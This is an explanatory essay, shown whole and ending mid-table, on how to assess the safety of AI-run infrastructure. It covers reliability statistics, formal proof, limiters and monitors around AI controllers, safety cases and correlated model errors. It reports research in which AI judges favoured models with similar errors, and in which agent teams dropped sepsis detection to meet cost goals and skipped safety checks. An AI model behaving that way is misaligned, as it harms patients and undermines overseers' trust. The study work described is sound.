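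Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. It also cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, which explains that if someone knows only that a program has run for ten years without failing, the odds that it will run for another ten are about even. The chance that it will survive one more year is 91 percent, which is very far from one failure in a billion hours.

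This limit applied to software long before modern AI. Airliners depend on flight-control programs that nobody has tested for 340,000 years, yet those programs rarely cause crashes. Regulators also rely on other evidence, including careful design, line-by-line review and backup systems. Some of that evidence is missing for AI, because no engineer can review a large model line by line. Formal proof could also provide evidence, but it has its own limits.

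Many uses of AI don't need such extreme reliability. If the worst result of a failure is a late train, one failure in 100,000 hours may be good enough, and a company running 1,000 units could demonstrate that rate in under two weeks. The strictest targets are for failures that could kill many people at once.

### When the count starts again

The rule of three assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but AI suppliers often change their models. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A utility that had tested the old model for months would then have been using one it had never tested.

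If a supplier replaces its model every three months, a utility with 1,000 units could collect about 2.2 million hours of operation before each change. At best, that would be enough to show that the system fails less than once in 730,000 hours. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 1.4 million units over the same three months.

Even a change of settings can make a system less reliable. When Kelly and colleagues had Gemini 4 Carbon reason less before answering, its 16-out-of-16 score fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent. A manager might make the same change to save money without thinking of it as an update.

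A change in the surroundings, such as a storm unlike any in a forecasting model's training data, can have the same effect. Kelly and colleagues found a small version of this problem with riddles. When they changed an important detail of a well-known one, models sometimes still gave the answer to the original.

Throwing away all the old evidence after every change would be excessive, though. If an update only corrects the spelling of one menu item, the old record is still a good guide. Engineers can also rerun earlier tests on the new version and run it alongside the old one for a while. How much of the record still applies after a change of model is a matter of judgement, with no accepted formula.

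### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best example of a large fleet building up a safety record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to road deaths. The American death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

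Less severe crashes are more common, so evidence about them arrives sooner. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo published a study of 56.7 million driverless miles. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. The company has an interest in the result, and the serious-injury figure is based on a handful of crashes, but this is still much stronger evidence of safety than a benchmark score. The record was too short to show whether the cars also reduce deaths, because human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Waymo's total mileage has since more than doubled.

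Self-driving cars only have to be safer than human drivers, which is a far easier standard to meet than one failure in a billion hours. In much of infrastructure, it would also be fair to compare AI with what it would replace, such as a tired operator or a 30-year-old program.

Adding up miles across a fleet makes sense because all the cars run nearly the same software. But sharing software also means the cars can all fail together. A thousand cars driving for a year provide a thousand years of experience with faults that strike one car at a time, but only one year of experience with events that affect every car at once, such as a bad update or a citywide power cut, which has already stalled driverless taxis. By the rule of three, a year without a fleet-wide failure shows only that such failures happen less than about three times a year.

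## What formal proof can and cannot establish

Testers can try only some of the situations a system will meet, while a formal proof can cover all those that fall within its assumptions, including ones nobody has thought of. A proof consists of a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, a specification, and a derivation, a chain of logical steps from the model to the specification. A program called a proof checker can confirm every step of the derivation, but not that the model matches the world or that the specification states the right requirements.

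### A valve and a pressure limit

Suppose a gas tank may burst above 10 bar, and a controller opens and closes the valve that fills it. The specification is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. The model consists of these assumptions:

- The tank starts empty.
- Pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar a second while the valve is open or closing, and doesn't rise once it is shut.
- The valve takes at most 2 seconds to close.
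- The controller reads a pressure sensor once a second, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 bar.

The controller has one rule. It may open the valve only after a reading below 9.2 bar, and after any other reading it closes the valve or keeps it closed. The derivation is short:

1. After a reading below 9.2 bar, the true pressure is below 9.3.
2. By the next reading, a second later, it is still below 9.5.
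3. If that reading is 9.2 or more, the valve starts to close. The pressure can rise by another 0.4 bar in the 2 seconds this takes, so it stays below 9.9.
4. It rises no further until a reading below 9.2 lets the valve open again, which leads back to step 1.

The pressure therefore stays below 9.9 bar however long the tank is in use. A tester could run the tank for a year without encountering the worst combination of a slow valve and a sensor that reads low.

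All four steps of the proof would still be valid even if the tank exploded. Rust could slow the valve to 5 seconds, which would let the pressure reach 10.5 bar. A fire next to the tank could heat the gas while the valve was shut, a possibility the model excludes. The specification could also be wrong, if a weakened weld now fails at 9 bar. And a controller that never opened the valve would meet the specification even if a hospital depended on the tank for oxygen. Engineers distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, and proving one does not prove the other.

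### What engineers have proved

The best-known proofs cover software that other software depends on. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. In 2009, its developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. CompCert is a compiler that translates programs written in the language C into machine instructions. Its proof shows that the translation doesn't change what the program does.

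Estimates of the labour required for formal proof differ. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives about 27 person-years for seL4's 9,300 lines of code and six for CompCert. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives 20 and three. The estimates probably differ because they include different amounts of tool-building and later work. By either estimate, each year of expert labour on seL4 produced fewer than 500 lines of proved code.

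Formally proved software has held up well in tests. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers and found more than 325 bugs. They used about six years of computer time testing CompCert, a formally proved compiler, and found no program that its latest version translated wrongly. The American defence research agency DARPA put seL4 and other proved software into vehicles, including a helicopter, and hired experts to attack them. The attackers started with full control of the helicopter's camera software but could not get from there to the flight controls.

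Rail signalling has used proof for longer. Paris opened the driverless Métro Line 14 in 1998, with proofs covering the software that keeps trains apart and triggers emergency braking. A year later, the engineers reported that no later test had found an error in the proved code. Proof suits signalling because the main requirement is easy to write down (two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track) and the equipment stays the same for decades.

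*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) describes considerable disagreement over whether formal proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. Until recently, the cost alone was a good reason to doubt that they were.

### Small neural networks

Some of the first proofs about neural networks concerned ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. It takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and chooses one of five instructions, such as a strong right turn. Its designers trained small neural networks to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, for example that one of them always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They also found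 a case in which a network did not meet one of its requirements.

Each network has 300 units that can be on or off, so there are 2^300 possible combinations (about 2 × 10^90), too many for any computer to check one by one. Verification tools instead calculate bounds on what the network can produce over a whole range of inputs, which lets them rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. When the bounds are too loose, the tools split the range into smaller pieces.

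Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the problems that these tools now attempt:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small simulated drone | 275 | It returns to stable flight |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | It gives suitable instructions |
| Power-flow predictor for a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Its predictions barely exceed the grid's physical limits, if at all |
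| Image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to a picture don't change the label |

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 1,300 times as many parameters as even the image classifier. The table also overstates the tools' abilities, because it lists the problems they attempted, not just the ones they solved. The requirement for the image classifier covers only slight changes to particular pictures. The competition included transformers, the type of network behind language models, but the two in the transformer benchmark had fewer than 80,000 parameters and labelled only about 60 percent of pictures correctly.

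The power-flow problem is the most relevant to infrastructure. A neural network predicts how a grid should run at a given level of demand, and the tools check whether slightly different demand could make its prediction break limits on voltage, generation or the load on a line. The changes in demand used in the benchmark don't exactly match physical laws. A tool might therefore prove something useful about the network and still leave an engineer unsure how it would behave on a real grid in a heatwave.

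### Where proved software still fails

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). All three systems keep copies of data on several computers and make sure the copies agree, which is notoriously hard to program.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three systems. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. One server crashed when only part of a client's message arrived, because it assumed that the operating system would always deliver the message in one piece. Another system assumed that the network never duplicates or loses messages, although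 its type of connection can do both. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could have caused the tools to approve an incorrect program.

None of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers agree. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs had removed the hardest errors and left the ones at the interfaces. The interfaces were usually only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for them that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

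These were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to support a general rate. The pattern is still a useful guide for infrastructure, where software meets sensors, motors, radio links and staff. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, reaches a similar view of newer systems built from a proved design. It concludes that the formal design prevented a vast number of bugs, but that the finished code is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions.

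### The case for demanding proof

Some researchers want proof to become a condition for using powerful AI. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false mathematical statement or do what is provably impossible. Limits that rest on mathematics would therefore hold even against an AI that could outwit its operators. The paper proposes building such limits into computers, machines and institutions, and calls this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence.

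The AI would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends meets the safety rules, and a small checker would block any action without a valid proof. Nobody would need to understand how the AI works. In the tank example, the AI would have to prove that the pressure would stay below 10 bar if the valve were opened. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, much as a finished sudoku takes only a minute to check.

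*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a family of methods. Each needs a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a blackout in a year is below one in a million. Society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and the paper argues that equally safety-critical AI should meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to show that a system is safe before using it.

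ARIA began funding work on this idea in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, initially led by David Dalrymple. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

ARIA has since moved the programme's emphasis to general verification tools and cybersecurity, and cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that there was little point in paying a team to train specialised ones. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely to come in time to matter.

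ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page gives the programme's total budget as £59 million. Eight new projects share £22 million to prove properties of production software and hardware, including code used on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. The most developed physical application the page describes is in pharmaceutical supply chains, where a team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. The team is now working with companies on trials. The page reports no AI controller with formally proved properties for a power grid or waterworks.

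ARIA abandoned physical systems for reasons other than a failed attempt to prove one safe, so the change is weak evidence about whether such a proof is possible. But this was the boldest part of the idea, it remains untested, and the programme ends in 2027.

### The critics

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that the world model can't be good enough, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and such data are rarely available outside a laboratory. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of proof have mostly dismissed them.

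*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that proving a new molecule harmless would require modelling what it does in the human body, which the speaker thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker welcomes formally verified software tools but doesn't consider them a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

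*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. This is a remote worry for a power station, where the model behind a proof is far more likely to become wrong because a contractor replaced a pump and didn't update the drawings.

"Harm" is also hard to specify. Suppose a city wants proof that its water AI will never hurt anyone. Somebody has to write down how much chlorine is too much, how long a district can go without water, and whether the answer changes if the district has a dialysis clinic. Each rule leaves out some cases. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that such limits are fundamental rather than practical. As part of the argument, the paper proves that even simplified versions of an AI checking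 the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete, so no known method can solve all large cases quickly. But this result concerns the hardest cases, and engineers can choose designs that avoid them.

Proving that each part of a system is safe may not prove that the whole system is safe. Suppose two neighbouring substations can each carry 100 megawatts. Each has a controller that sends any excess to the other, and a proof that the controller never overloads its own substation as long as the neighbour has room. If the loads are 110 and 70 megawatts, the second substation can take the first one's excess. If they are 110 and 105, each controller relies on spare capacity that the other substation doesn't have. Both proofs are still correct, but neither proof's assumption holds. To catch this, someone would have to model the two substations together, along with every other system they affect.

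Omohundro answered some of these objections in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that verifying every possible program is impossible but unnecessary, because engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Another commenter, who strongly supports proofs about code, still found the larger proposals wildly unrealistic.

Omohundro's reply works well for narrow hazards. The valve proof needs a pressure limit and a closing time, but not a model of human lungs. Many infrastructure requirements are similarly specific, such as a voltage range, a maximum water level, or a minimum distance between trains. The critics' case is stronger when the promise is that an AI will never cause any harm. A cascading failure is between these two cases, because its components are measurable but it involves many owners' equipment and depends on what people do during an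 outage.

### What AI-written proofs change

De Moura, who created Lean, one of the main languages for computer-checked proofs, wrote in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026) that AI agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks but that AI could not yet prove it correct. Within eight months, AI was producing proofs about real software on a scale that no human team had approached.

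In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel that universities use for teaching. The verification took 102 days, including the time to build the method. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the standard model of the processor it runs on.

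| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 9,300 | About 200,000 | 20 to 27 person-years |
| CompCert | Not given | 42,000 to 100,000 | 3 to 6 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 | About 1.6 million | Two researchers and AI agents, 102 days |

Even if both researchers worked on this full time, it took them about seven person-months. The systems and theorems differ, so this is only a rough measure of progress. Human expertise still mattered, since the two researchers laid out the overall plan and wrote the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper.

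Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude models, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, the proofs run to about 180 million lines. They cover the machine instructions themselves, so a faulty compiler can't undermine them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of automated testing had missed.

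The requirements came from existing tests, which feed a program random data to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a general statement, for example that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error, and proved it. This is a clever way to get specifications with little effort, but a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A billing program could meet such a specification and still overcharge every customer. Claude could go further with the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib because a published standard already existed, and it proved that the code follows that standard.

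The cost is falling too. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving all of seL4's roughly 70,000 to 140,000 goals with AI would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The estimate assumes that each goal costs as much as an average problem on existing benchmarks, about $12.60, and excludes the work of deciding what the goals should be.

Specification and modelling are now the hard part of formal verification. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, but mathematicians without that interest have run into the same problem.

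Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives an example of a formal statement that differs from the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean accepts the faulty statement and would reject only an attempted proof of it.

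Xena also looked at the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that neither stated nor proved the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did so, but anyone who saw a paper labelled "checked in Lean" might have assumed that its main theorem had been checked.

This problem is harder for infrastructure. Fermat's Last Theorem has a well-known statement to compare the code with, and the faulty version is false, so nobody can prove it by accident. A faulty specification for a control system is typically too weak, which makes it easier to prove. For example, a plant can meet the safety requirement "the valve closes whenever the reading exceeds 9.2 bar" and still explode if the valve is slow.

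AI can also write specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that wrote both the specifications and the proofs for three real software projects, producing more than 1,200 theorems and finding bugs in a drone's autopilot. But an AI that derives a specification from the code may describe what the program does, mistakes included, instead of what its users need. An engineer who knows the equipment still has to read the specification. That is much more feasible than reading 1.6 million lines of proof, though a specification can run to thousands of lines.

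Errors in proof checkers matter less than errors in specifications. People can check an important proof with more than one program, which can expose a checker's error but not a wrong specification. Lean, one such checker, recently had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already moved their proof from one checker to another.

Their theorem also shows that a huge proof can establish a modest claim. It describes what appears on the screen when a user types certain commands, but doesn't guarantee that anything appears at all, or that one program can't spy on another. The paper states these limits at the start, and the team checked separately that the system does produce output. But the theorem covers the processor model, the kernel and several programs in a single statement, so proofs of parts can be combined when one team designs them to fit together.

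Much of the software that runs power and payment systems is ordinary code. Operators may soon be able to afford proofs that rule out whole classes of faults in it, which would reduce the risk to infrastructure. Proofs help much less with a model that forecasts electricity demand, because no theorem establishes how people and the weather will behave.

### Proving a small limiter around an unproved AI

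The valve rule doesn't depend on what decides to fill the tank. If an AI chose when to open the valve by predicting gas prices, the rule would still block it after any reading of 9.2 bar or more. The proof would be the same whether the AI had a thousand parameters or a trillion. A device that enforces such a rule is a limiter, a small, proved component that overrides a large, unproved one.

Ammann describes a fuller design in which a main controller, which may be an AI, runs the process while a monitor watches for trouble. If the monitor detects any, a backup controller takes over. Engineers certify the combination, which avoids nearly everything that makes neural networks hard to verify. The design could stop all but a tiny fraction of an AI's errors from causing physical damage.

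Limiters reduce performance somewhat. The tank can hold 10 bar, but the rule starts closing the valve at 9.2. If the valve might take 5 seconds to close, the threshold would have to fall to 8.7. Managers who see unused capacity every day will be tempted to raise the threshold.

Limiters also need a safe action to fall back on. Shutting a valve or stopping a train is usually safe, but an aircraft in flight can't stop, and neither can a grid that supplies hospitals. A limiter also depends on its sensors, so if it and the AI rely on the same faulty gauge, neither will detect the fault. And an AI can do damage without crossing any limit, for instance by leaving the oxygen tank half empty before a holiday weekend.

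The biggest weakness, for cascading failures, is that many limiters can act at once. German rules once required small solar installations to disconnect if the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 hertz, which was harmless when there were few of them. By about 2011 there were so many that a brief rise in frequency could have suddenly switched off several gigawatts and destabilised the European grid. The government ordered grid operators to refit hundreds of thousands of installations so that they would not all disconnect together. Every installation had met its specification, so checking them one at a time would not have revealed the flaw.

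### Does a lack of proof mean danger?

Nobody has formally proved that AI-run infrastructure is safe, but this doesn't show that it is dangerous, since nobody has formally proved that bicycles or aspirin are safe either.

A lack of proof is strong evidence of danger only if a safe system would probably have had a proof. Suppose we estimate a 10 percent chance that a system is dangerous, and that 1 percent of safe systems of its kind have proofs while no dangerous ones do. Learning that this system has no proof should raise our estimate only to about 10.1 percent. But if experts tried to prove a specific property and failed, and they would have succeeded with 80 percent of safe systems and no dangerous ones, our estimate should rise to about 36 percent. If they find a case in which the system breaks its specification, as Katz and colleagues did with ACAS Xu, the violation is certain and we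 no longer need to estimate its probability.

Most engineering manages without formal proof because engineers have other grounds for confidence. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will almost certainly hold 39. Engineers know how steel fails, they add a margin for what they don't know, and they have a century of records from similar bridges. Bridges also don't usually fail at the same time, so a cracked beam in one rarely coincides with cracks in the others.

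AI weakens each of these grounds. Success with one request is weaker evidence of success with the next, frequent model changes keep track records short, and thousands of copies can share one flaw. Ordinary software has some of these problems too, but engineers can at least read its code. Some of the usual reasons for thinking a system safe are therefore missing for AI, and something else has to replace them, though this doesn't show that an AI system is dangerous.

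The stakes determine whether that should shift the burden of argument to the people who want to use AI. Suppose an AI controller would save a utility $10 million a year, and its worst failure would cost $50 billion. The saving is worth the risk only if that failure happens less than once in 5,000 years. If the evidence can show only that it happens less than once in 100 years, the utility hasn't made its case, even though the true rate may be far lower. A month's trial is enough for software that plans station cleaning, where the worst failure might cost a few thousand dollars.

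This is a rule for making decisions when the facts are uncertain, and it is the most defensible reading of the threshold that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. It applies most strongly when the harm would be large and hard to reverse, when other kinds of evidence are weak, and when keeping the old system a while longer has few drawbacks. It also applies to the old system if that has a poor safety record.

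### Safety cases

Many industries settle such questions with a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for each claim. British regulators began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Nuclear plants and railways use them too.

A safety case for the gas tank with an AI controller might be laid out like this:

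| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The limiter keeps the pressure below 10 bar if its assumptions hold | Formal proof |
| The valve closes within 2 seconds | Records of 10,000 closures, and a monthly test |
| The limiter and the AI don't rely on the same sensor | Inspection of the wiring |
| The hospital has oxygen if the tank shuts down | A reserve supply, and a drill twice a year |

The proof fills one row, and the other rows cover what it had to assume or leave out. A safety case is therefore a more realistic demand than a proof of the entire system. It also lets a reviewer see which claim is weakest. Here that may well be the claim about the valve, since 10,000 closures without a slow one show only that fewer than about one in 3,300 closures is slow.

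A safety case depends on somebody being willing to find fault with it. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. A company that writes the safety case for its own AI, under pressure to launch, could make the same mistake.

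Safety cases for the most powerful AI models are new, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is one attempt to rethink their foundations. In one existing template, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of a serious cyberattack, so it doesn't matter whether it would attempt one. That argument won't work for an AI that runs a substation, because the AI must be able to open the breakers to do its job. Its safety case would have to show that it rarely opens them wrongly, and that the systems in neighbouring substations wouldn't do so for the same reason on the same day.

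## Experiments on shared errors and on groups of AI systems

To argue that neighbouring substations won't open their breakers wrongly on the same day, an engineer needs to know how often different AI systems make the same mistake. Counting how often they agree doesn't answer this, because two good models mostly agree by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a standard correction called error consistency. Suppose two models each get 90 percent of questions right and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so their results will match on 82 percent by chance. Error consistency measures how far the real figure exceeds that:

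k = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the results match on 91 percent of questions, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The models are then both wrong on 5.5 percent of questions instead of 1 percent, so the second model misses more than half of the first one's errors instead of a tenth.

This formula treats two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, treats them as a disagreement and also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. The difference matters when staff use one model to check another. Suppose neither breaker 4 nor breaker 7 should be opened. Staff can see that something is wrong if one model proposes opening breaker 4 and the other breaker 7, but the comparison gives them no warning if both propose breaker 4.

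### How often models share a wrong answer

The largest study of shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues. They measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
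| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. Goel and colleagues found the same trend using CAPA. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors were again correlated. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings used as the answer key, since an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

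The multiple-choice figures probably overstate the problem too. They use random guessing as the baseline, but test writers usually include a tempting wrong answer, which can lead models to the same error. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and two models that both give the right answer are then counted as sharing an error. This would happen most often with accurate models. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they don't cover any current model.

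Shared errors weaken the case for having one AI check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a Llama model as 67 percent correct, although the Llama model was more accurate. A utility choosing an AI reviewer would do better to test which mistakes each candidate catches than to pick the model with the highest score.

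### An older warning about redundancy

Engineers encountered shared errors in software long before language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on majority voting among separately written programs. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs.

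The programs were good, and six of them never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as there would have been if the programs had failed independently. Some programmers had made the same logical error, and others had made different errors that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Programs by different authors can still fail together when some parts of the problem are hard for everyone.

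The experiment also shows that redundancy can help even when many of the programs' failures overlap. No more than eight of the 27 versions failed on the same input, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. An engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have badly overestimated the reliability of a small group of them, but would still have been right to use more than one.

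### How much it helps to use different suppliers

Buying models from different companies does little to prevent shared wrong answers. On the HELM questions, Kim and colleagues estimate that when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time if they come from different companies and about 62 percent if they come from the same one. Accuracy has a larger effect. For models from different companies, the rate rises to about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a company mattered more on the Hugging Face questions, where it raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an underlying design added another 8.

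*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports a similar pattern in trading decisions. Seven models each responded to 64 market situations, and the researchers compared the part of each response that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Having the same supplier made no significant difference, but with only 21 pairs, the test could easily have missed a small effect. Even averaging the decisions of many such models would remove only about half of the unexplained variation. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, cite a stronger result, in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

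These results concern bad judgement. Using different suppliers protects much better against an outage or a faulty update, because a bad update to one company's model doesn't alter another's. A hospital that can switch to a second supplier may therefore be well prepared for a data centre failure but poorly prepared for a question that both models get wrong.

This protection depends on the underlying models being different. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, so buying both as a safeguard would have added almost no protection. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

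A buyer may have no way to notice that different suppliers rely on the same model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes a supply chain in which large cloud companies provide general models, other firms adapt them for particular industries, and a regulated company uses the result. The developer knows the model's weaknesses, the user knows what it is used for, and commercial secrecy keeps them from sharing that information. Suppose ten water companies buy from five software firms, two companies to each firm, and four of the firms build on the same model. A fault in that model could affect eight of the ten water companies, even though the market appears to have five suppliers.

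Nobody appears to publish how many infrastructure products depend on each model or cloud provider, so the largest number of products that a single fault could affect is unknown. Regulators could find out fairly cheaply by requiring suppliers to disclose which models and cloud providers their products depend on.

### Teams that check less than one agent does

Groups of agents can also fail because of how they divide the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. In the team, one agent acted as project manager, split the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent.

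The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. That brings the average to at least $1,445 even if everyone else is sent home for $500 each, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

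Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 and 5 points for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on another task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave.

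The researchers blame much of the sepsis gap on diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss sick patients, and to try to fix the problem when they noticed it. Once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

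Each of these changes to the team raised the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the five models:

| Change to the team | Gain over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 13 points (could be chance) |
| A written safety specification for everyone | 15 points |
| One agent in charge of the whole system's safety | 26 points |
| Both a specification and a safety lead | 32 points |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The successful safety lead had a duty to look for such problems and could also change any file, whichever agent had written it.

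All five models were Anthropic's, one of them also labelled the agents' behaviour, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks in which safety conflicts with cost. But infrastructure has many such conflicts, as well as gaps between teams' responsibilities. If two substation controllers each rely on the other substation having spare capacity, someone has to be responsible for checking the two together.

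### Agents that work for different people

The agents in that experiment belonged to one team, but on a real grid, a power company's agent and a data centre's agent would serve owners who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this situation in 77 scenarios, in which agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group booking or a queue for software changes. It compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone.

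The computing budget produced the largest differences. Between 4 and 16 researchers wanted more computing than they could have, so somebody had to put the important jobs first. The table gives the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result:

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
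| Separate agents that can't | 7% | 2% |

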